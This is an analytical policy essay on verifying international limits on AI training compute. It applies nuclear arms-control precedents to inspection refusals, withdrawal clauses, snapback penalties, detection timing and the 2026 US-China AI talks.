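Suppose that 10 states out of 100 cheat, and that 80% of cheaters and 20% of honest states refuse access. Then 8 cheaters and 18 honest states refuse, so a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 10% to about 31% (8 in 26). If instead 60% of honest states refuse because they fear attack, 54 honest states refuse, and the probability rises only to about 13% (8 in 62).

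| Why honest states refuse | Share of honest states that refuse | Chance of cheating after a refusal | Chance of cheating after a state agrees to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some have secrets to protect | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Many fear attack | 60% | 13% | 5.3% |
| Few have a reason, because the request reveals little | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |

The last column gives the probability before the inspectors have found anything. The final row shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the request. If honest states could grant it with little harm to themselves, a refusal would be fairly strong evidence, though not proof. Saddam would have kept foreigners out of his palaces with or without hidden weapons, so his refusal was very weak evidence that he had any. Similarly, Iran's refusal to open bombed sites under threat of another attack is weaker evidence about its uranium than it would have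 been in peacetime.

The result also depends on what an official believed beforehand, so two officials who agree on every fact about a refusal can still draw different conclusions from it. Someone who thought that half of such states cheat would put the probability of cheating at 80% in the first row and 57% in the second. In *Wellen and Ford*, an email exchange from 2010, the former US official Christopher Ford observed that American conservatives tend to have less trust in an adversary's good faith.

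The shares of honest and cheating states that refuse are not fixed either, because states decide whether to refuse partly based on the consequences. If other governments treated every refusal as proof of guilt, more honest states would accept risky inspections, and more cheaters would let inspectors in and rely on hiding their violations well.

### When refusing is cheaper than getting caught

In its simplest form, an agreement deters cheating when:

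chance of detection × penalty > expected gain from cheating

Suppose a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 40 if penalized. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the violation, the expected penalty is 20, which outweighs the gain. The penalty deters the state only if it expects others to impose it. Iran had little reason to fear the vote that sent its case to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action.

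A state that plans to cheat can also refuse the inspectors first. Suppose that satellites and spies alone have a 5% chance of detecting the violation. The expected penalty falls to 2, and if refusal carries no penalty, the state now expects to gain from cheating. The inspectors' 50% chance of detecting the violation has no effect because they never get in. To restore deterrence, refusal itself must carry a penalty of more than 8, whether or not anyone finds a violation.

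In 2009, *The Foreign Service Journal*, the magazine of the American diplomats' association, carried a related warning that an agreement whose members cannot detect violations may tempt them to cheat.

An honest state would face the same penalty for refusing as a cheating one. If it thinks that admitting inspectors would expose it to an attack, and counts that risk as a loss of 15, it will refuse and accept a penalty of 9. A penalty of 16 would make it admit them, but only if the agreement was worth more than 15 to it. Otherwise it would not join.

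Many countries punish drivers who refuse a breath test about as severely as those who fail one. Some who refuse may be sober, but without the rule, drunk drivers would refuse. The presumption of a violation that Baker and colleagues suggest likewise makes more sense as a way to deter refusals than as a conclusion about guilt, since the evidence may support only a 13% chance of cheating. That is a poor basis for bombing a country, but it need not rule out a limited penalty that every member accepted in advance.

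The model by Coe and Vaynman adds time to the simple condition. Leaving out the discount it applies to future gains, the state that might arm keeps a deal when:

(s + d × (1 − s)) × S ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses if it is caught or if its new weapons become known. G is how much more the cheater gets from success than from punishment, and k is the cost of trying.

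With invented values of S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1, the deal requires a detection chance of at least 11% if the chance of success per period is 10%, and 57% if it is 30%. Monitoring therefore has to improve sharply as cheating gets faster. This is a problem for limits on AI training because a large data center can finish a prohibited run within weeks.

In this model the state can also openly shut out the monitors and then start to arm. It gives up the chance to arm unnoticed for a while, because the rival responds at once. Real governments often fail to respond as the model assumes.

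Even the certainty of being caught would not deter a state that stood to gain more from cheating than it would lose from the penalty. Daley raises this possibility for AI. Daley's proposal that the United States and China declare large training runs to each other in advance assumes that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that did expect this would want to surprise its rival, and better monitoring would not change that.

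### Who decides how much is enough

Detection is never certain, so somebody has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The preface to SIPRI's 1985 study asks what scale of evasion would matter militarily, and notes that governments argue about this internally as well as with each other. The Congressional Research Service calls the final judgment on compliance "essentially a political, rather than technical, process."

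Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that governments in the test ban talks agreed on verification when influential people at home and abroad wanted a treaty and believed that workable checks would not cost too much. Opponents of a treaty used the real difficulties of verification to block it. The study ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a US priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily, so better seismometers could not have produced a treaty then.

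In the 1970s the American standard was "adequate" verification. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced it with the stricter test of "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspection.

One reply is that a good standard can be fairly objective. Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites a definition by Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, under which monitoring must detect cheating in time to respond before the cheater gains a strategic advantage. For AI, engineers can compare the length of a prohibited training run with the time between inspections. But officials still have to judge what counts as an advantage. The State Department could say that a few extra Russian warheads did not threaten the United States because it had decades of experience with arsenals of that size. No government has comparable experience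 with secretly trained AI models.

Coe and Vaynman argue instead that domestic opponents are powerful only because of the trade-off. If states could safely grant enough access to satisfy a rival's hardliners, the hardliners would have little to object to. The missile talks support this, since an agreement followed once satellites could verify compliance.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports both sides. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. Later in the decade it proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. That solved a technical problem, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. But the Soviet leaders also changed their minds about secrets that had not themselves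 changed, deciding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

Gallagher's argument therefore holds, within limits set by physics and engineering. Daley similarly argues that instruments have detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates, but politicians choose how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, as they did over the three or seven inspections in 1963. Daley proposes that experts test evasion methods beforehand, against scenarios the parties have agreed on, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new engineering dispute whenever a deal is close, but only if both governments trusted the testers.

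Political agreement is also easier to lose than technical progress. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the 1985 study, observes that a technical problem "once solved is never unsolved", while relations between governments can turn hostile almost overnight. Inspectors still know how to count the warheads on a Russian missile, but they have not had permission to do so since 2020.

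### Better monitoring and better spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argued that better technology does not always help, even though it lets states learn more with less intrusion, because the information that shows compliance can also have military uses. Daley applies this to AI agreements. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with power data, satellite images and job advertisements, even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready.

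The host also has to consider what better AI might extract from the same records years later, so it may restrict what it hands over. The other side is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the host more worried about spying. Each improvement in analysis could make agreement harder.

Daley's argument applies to data that the host chooses to provide, so the history of satellites does not contradict it. Better satellite cameras made the 1972 missile agreement possible, but satellites need no permission, so the Soviet Union could not respond to the improvement by withdrawing its consent.

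Even there, technology can reduce what a check gives away. The missile factory sensor did this, and the hashes and isolated computers that researchers propose for data centers are meant to do the same. Daley uses "filterability" for the requirement that the host should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley points out that this does not show that a whole system would withstand a government determined to learn more.

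Better spying might make some access easier to grant. If a rival can already estimate the size of a data center from its cooling towers, the host loses less by declaring how many chips are inside. The same is not true of training code or military jobs on the same chips, which outsiders cannot see and a check on training might expose. For those, Daley's warning is hard to answer until someone has built a filtering device and let hostile experts attack it. If a device withstood those attacks, a host that refused it would look much more suspicious, because an honest state would have little reason to refuse.

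## Writing a treaty for the day cooperation stops

A treaty cannot keep inspectors in a country that has decided to expel them, but its drafters can settle in advance what other states will still be able to see, what consequences the expulsion will bring and how soon they will follow. For AI computing, the draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed clauses of this kind. Wasil and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues at Oxford, wrote mainly about verification methods, which help show which clauses a state could enforce.

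### Limits on things outsiders can see

The most durable limits apply to things that other states can count for themselves. SALT I froze missile launchers for this reason, and the naval treaties that Harack and colleagues cite limited fleets that nobody expected to be able to hide. For AI, such a clause might read:

> No party shall operate a data center that draws more than 100 megawatts for computing, except at the sites listed in the annex.

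The clause would also need a margin for error. Epoch AI expects its satellite estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power about 80% of the time. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, a site that draws 100 megawatts would appear to draw more than 140 about one time in ten, and a site that draws 200 megawatts would appear to draw less than 140 about as often. The parties would have to agree on how to estimate power as well as on the limit.

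In the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons. Many seismologists replied that the American formula for estimating yields from seismic waves gave figures that were too high, because the waves lose less strength under the Soviet test site than under Nevada.

Scher and colleagues made the opposite choice. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is far too small for satellites to check, so most of the evidence of compliance would be lost if inspectors left. But a limit that satellites can check permits a lot of training. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

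### Concealment and interference

The draft takes its ban on interference and deliberate concealment from Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also keeps the condition that the concealment must "impede" verification, the wording behind the deadlock over Soviet telemetry. An AI treaty could instead name the forbidden act, as START I did:

> No party shall install AI chips underground or under water, or disguise the cooling equipment of a data center.

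Unlike the 1972 treaty, the draft defines national technical means, and its definition includes "cyber" capabilities. Taken literally, a promise not to interfere with them could stop a company from removing a foreign government's spyware from its network. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, but governments disagree about whether that includes hacking for intelligence. A clause that protected only satellites would be easier to accept.

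Promises not to interfere with monitoring satellites usually end with the treaty that contains them, as New START's did in February 2026. Drafters could put them in a separate agreement with no expiry date, so that a quarrel over inspections would not automatically end that protection.

The draft also protects people who report violations. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards agreements do not. Parties would have to void secrecy contracts that prevent such reports, refrain from retaliation, and offer asylum and safe passage to informants and their families. A government that had just expelled inspectors would be unlikely to let informants leave, but those already abroad would still benefit.

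### Refusing access

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board may report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The board does not have to prove diversion. It reported North Korea in April 1993, about seven weeks after the agency requested a special inspection, which North Korea refused. But the agreement permits a report without requiring one, and in Iran's case 15 months passed between the finding of noncompliance and the report.

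Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted in November 2002, went further by declaring that any failure by Iraq to cooperate fully with inspectors would be a "further material breach" of its obligations. It warned of "serious consequences" without saying what they were or who would decide on them. The United States and Britain invaded four months later, while the Council was still divided over whether to authorize force.

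The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a different weakness, the power of a few states to block an inspection. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on the convention's, but they let a single council member block one. The convention's rule is untested, because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

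Under the draft, a host that kept inspectors out after the council had approved a visit would be breaking the agreement. The council would also need consensus to penalize it, so the host could veto the penalty if it were a member. Another party could still act alone, using sabotage or military force as a last resort if it had credible evidence of a violation. The draft has no automatic penalty between the vetoed vote and the use of force. One possibility would be:

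> If a party does not admit inspectors to a site within 24 hours, the others shall count the site's full estimated capacity against that party's limit until inspectors have entered.

This penalty does not require anyone to decide that the host is guilty, and the host can end it by letting inspectors in. It would work only under a treaty that capped each country's total computing. Iran's experience suggests making an exception for sites under attack, while still requiring the host to submit written reports.

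### Leaving with notice

Most arms treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. They differ mainly in how much notice they require:

| Agreement | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended in December 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, paused with a day left, and declared its exit complete in January 2003 |
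| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 6 months | The clause is not yet in force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Nobody used it; Russia "suspended" its participation in 2023 |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | 12 months | Never in force |

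Notice periods have worked when the departing state chose to observe them and the weapons took a long time to build. Japan's two years' notice gave its rivals time to respond because a large battleship took about four years to build. North Korea used up nearly all its notice period in 1993 and claimed a decade later that only one day remained. By then it had expelled the inspectors, and it tested a weapon in 2006. Russia avoided New START's notice period by suspending its participation, which the treaty did not provide for. An AI treaty could close that gap by counting suspension as withdrawal.

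Three months' notice of withdrawal would be too short for an AI treaty. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. The treaty's limits would still bind it legally until the notice period ended, but it could use those months to prepare and would still have the chips when the period ended.

The draft deals with this by requiring the departing state, during the 12 months, to send its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the council approves, or to permanently disable them. The state would also remain subject to military action after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

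The rule would be very expensive for a large AI power, which would deter it from leaving but also from joining. A state with ten gigawatts of AI data centers would have to surrender or destroy about $380 billion worth, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt. A state angry enough to leave might refuse. The draft's commentary mentions alternatives that need less cooperation from a departing state, such as putting important data centers in third countries, where other parties could seize them, or using chips with licenses that expire. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to accept the first of these for their military computing.

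### Penalties that need no vote

The 2015 Iran deal included an unusual voting rule to get around vetoes. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a party to the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to perform its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not protect Iran from this with a veto, because the sanctions returned if the Council did nothing.

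The United States tried to use this "snapback" in August 2020, two years after it left the deal, but most Council members said it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on August 28, 2025, a few weeks before the option was due to expire. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China refused to recognize them. The rule worked as its drafters intended, but it did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement on inspections two months after the sanctions returned.

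An AI treaty could apply the same reversal to trade in chips:

> If a party expels inspectors or disconnects monitoring equipment, exports of AI chips, memory and chipmaking equipment to it shall stop after 48 hours. They shall resume only if two-thirds of the parties agree.

The 48 hours would leave time to repair a broken cable. This would be a significant change from the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which sanctions depend on a council decision. Daley suggests graduated consequences, agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. That would suit a US-China agreement better, since China cannot cut off America's supply of chips but both countries would lose from a halt in trade.

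### Evidence that is already abroad

The CTBTO's stations send their data to Vienna as they collect it. When four Russian radionuclide stations stopped reporting in August 2019, the organization still had everything they had sent before. By contrast, the centrifuge recordings that Iran kept from 2021 never left the country.

For a data center, the cheapest version of this clause concerns hashes:

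> Operators shall send the hash of every monitored record to an archive in a third country within an hour.

The archive would be useful only if the host later produced the records behind the hashes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the US and Chinese governments would each already hold an unfiltered copy of everything the technical body had collected, but each would have been showing its own data to the other for years.

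A compromise would be to store encrypted copies of the records in a third country. The copies would be useless after the host withdrew if opening them required its key. Letting two other parties open them together would avoid this, but the host would have to trust at least one of them to refuse. Hashes and the chip register are the easiest records to start with because neither reveals what the host's chips are computing.

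### Control of new supplies

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, but the reactor kept running until 2010. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally required buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear work, though they made an exception for India in 2008.

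In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back what they had sold if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. A chip contract could include a similar condition:

> The supplying state may recall AI chips if the buyer's government withdraws from this agreement or refuses inspection.

A supplier could not enforce a recall inside a hostile country, but the clause would give it a legal basis to seize any of the buyer's chips that were abroad, or to stop maintaining them. The draft also has a broader rule that only members may own chips or factories that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Governments could check compliance with such rules through customs data and inspections at chip factories, two methods on Wasil and colleagues' list that do not depend on the importing country's cooperation.

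Stopping chip supplies penalizes a country slowly. World AI computing capacity is doubling about every nine months, so after nine months a country that could not buy chips would have about half the capacity it would have had by keeping pace. It would lose almost nothing in the first month, which can be long enough for a prohibited run.

### The timing test

All these clauses depend on speed. A response can prevent a violation only if:

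detection delay + response time < time the violation needs

For AI, the time the violation needs is at least the length of the training run. A developer may take weeks more to fine-tune and deploy the model, but by then it can copy the finished model to other sites, so the length of the run is the safer figure. Earlier agreements allowed, or took, the following times to respond:

| Procedure | Time |
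|---|---|
| Access for a challenge inspection, draft by Scher and colleagues | 24 hours after the council agrees |
| Arrival of inspectors under the test-ban treaty | Within 6 days of a request |
| Answer to a question under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Up to 10 days |
| Access to a disputed site under the 2015 Iran deal | Up to 24 days |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days |
| IAEA board's report on Iran after finding noncompliance | 15 months |

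Sanctions would return too late to stop a 30-day run, even if monitors noticed the violation in its first hour. A dispute over access would use up all but six days of the run.

If an AI treaty allows one day for access, five days for an explanation and four days to decide and act, the process takes ten days. Monitors would then have to detect a 30-day run within its first 20 days to stop it. An operator could evade quarterly inspections on fixed dates by starting the run the day after one visit and finishing two months before the next.

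Surprise visits do better, but the way inspectors choose the dates matters. If they made exactly one visit in each 90-day quarter, on a random day, the operator could wait for the visit and then start, with at least 30 days left in two quarters out of three. If the inspectors instead visited with a 1 in 90 chance each day, the operator could never be sure of a safe period. The inspectors would still have only a 20% chance of arriving within 20 days of the start (1 − (89/90)^20).

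Continuous monitoring also takes time to detect a well-hidden run, because verifiers check only a sample of the records. In the earlier example, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP made up 1% of a month's work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chance of catching it in time depends on the number of checks:

| Monitoring | Chance of detection in the first 20 days |
|---|---|
| Quarterly visits on fixed dates | 0% |
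| Surprise visits, four a year on average | 20% |
| Continuous records, 10 checked a day | 87% |
| Continuous records, 30 checked a day | 99.8% |

The figures for visits assume that any inspector who arrives during the run will recognize it, and the figures for records use the same assumptions as the earlier example. Continuous monitoring clearly passes the test for this run if the parties respond within ten days.

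This safeguard fails against a host that expels everyone and uses the whole site. Other states would know at once, but 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days, well within the ten days. More frequent inspections would not help. The parties would have to respond faster or slow the violation by limiting how many chips a site can connect or how long a license lasts. The response would also have to stop the chips from running, which sanctions don't do.

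Scher and colleagues discuss this weakness. They estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. Their proposal leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, and it relies on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

### Testing before a treaty

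Drafters cannot apply the timing test until they know how long detection takes. For a nuclear test ban, governments learned this by experiment. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up of government-appointed seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. The group was to design an international exchange of seismic data, and governments would judge whether it was good enough for a treaty.

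The group ran three large trials. In 1984 several dozen countries exchanged short lists of measurements over the world weather service's communications network. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings of ground motion. The third trial began in 1995 with a prototype of the permanent system, including an international data center near Washington. By then governments were negotiating the test-ban treaty, and they could base its verification on equipment that already worked. They opened the treaty for signature in September 1996, 20 years after the group began.

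The group had time because an explosion in 1996 produced the same kinds of waves as one in 1976. AI changes much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After a five-year testing program it would have fallen 243-fold, so a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft begins monitoring. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and that restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

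Daley calls the group an imperfect model for AI and proposes short, revisable testing cycles, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit is a faster precedent than the group's work. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure explosions at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists took measurements in Nevada the following August, and American scientists did so in Kazakhstan in September. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

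In a comparable AI experiment, each side's engineers could try to hide a training run from the other's network taps at a small data center. Tests of taps, seals and chip counts would stay useful for years because they concern equipment, but tests of software that tells training from inference would need repeating whenever developers changed their methods.

### US-China talks in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not announced any joint testing. They held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on September 26 that the two governments had agreed to set up a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting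 AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The White House fact sheet did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). On November 10 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). He expected it to cover how to assess advanced models before their release (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan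 AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). It is unclear whether the November talks took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The next day, Bessent said one of these guardrails was that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

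None of the announced terms includes verification. Other states cannot tell from outside whether a person or a program ordered a strike. The incident channel depends on each government being willing to report its own failures. The 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches also relies on self-reporting, but satellites can detect an unannounced launch. Nobody abroad can see an AI system misbehaving inside a laboratory unless the effects spread beyond it.

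The American position also limits what could follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. That is hard to reconcile with the international technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but it may be compatible with reciprocal inspections. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other without an international inspectorate.

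Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the steps the two governments could take immediately. Their plan then adds annual confidential reports on the most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers, and advance notice of large training runs. Tests of methods for verifying chip use come after that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
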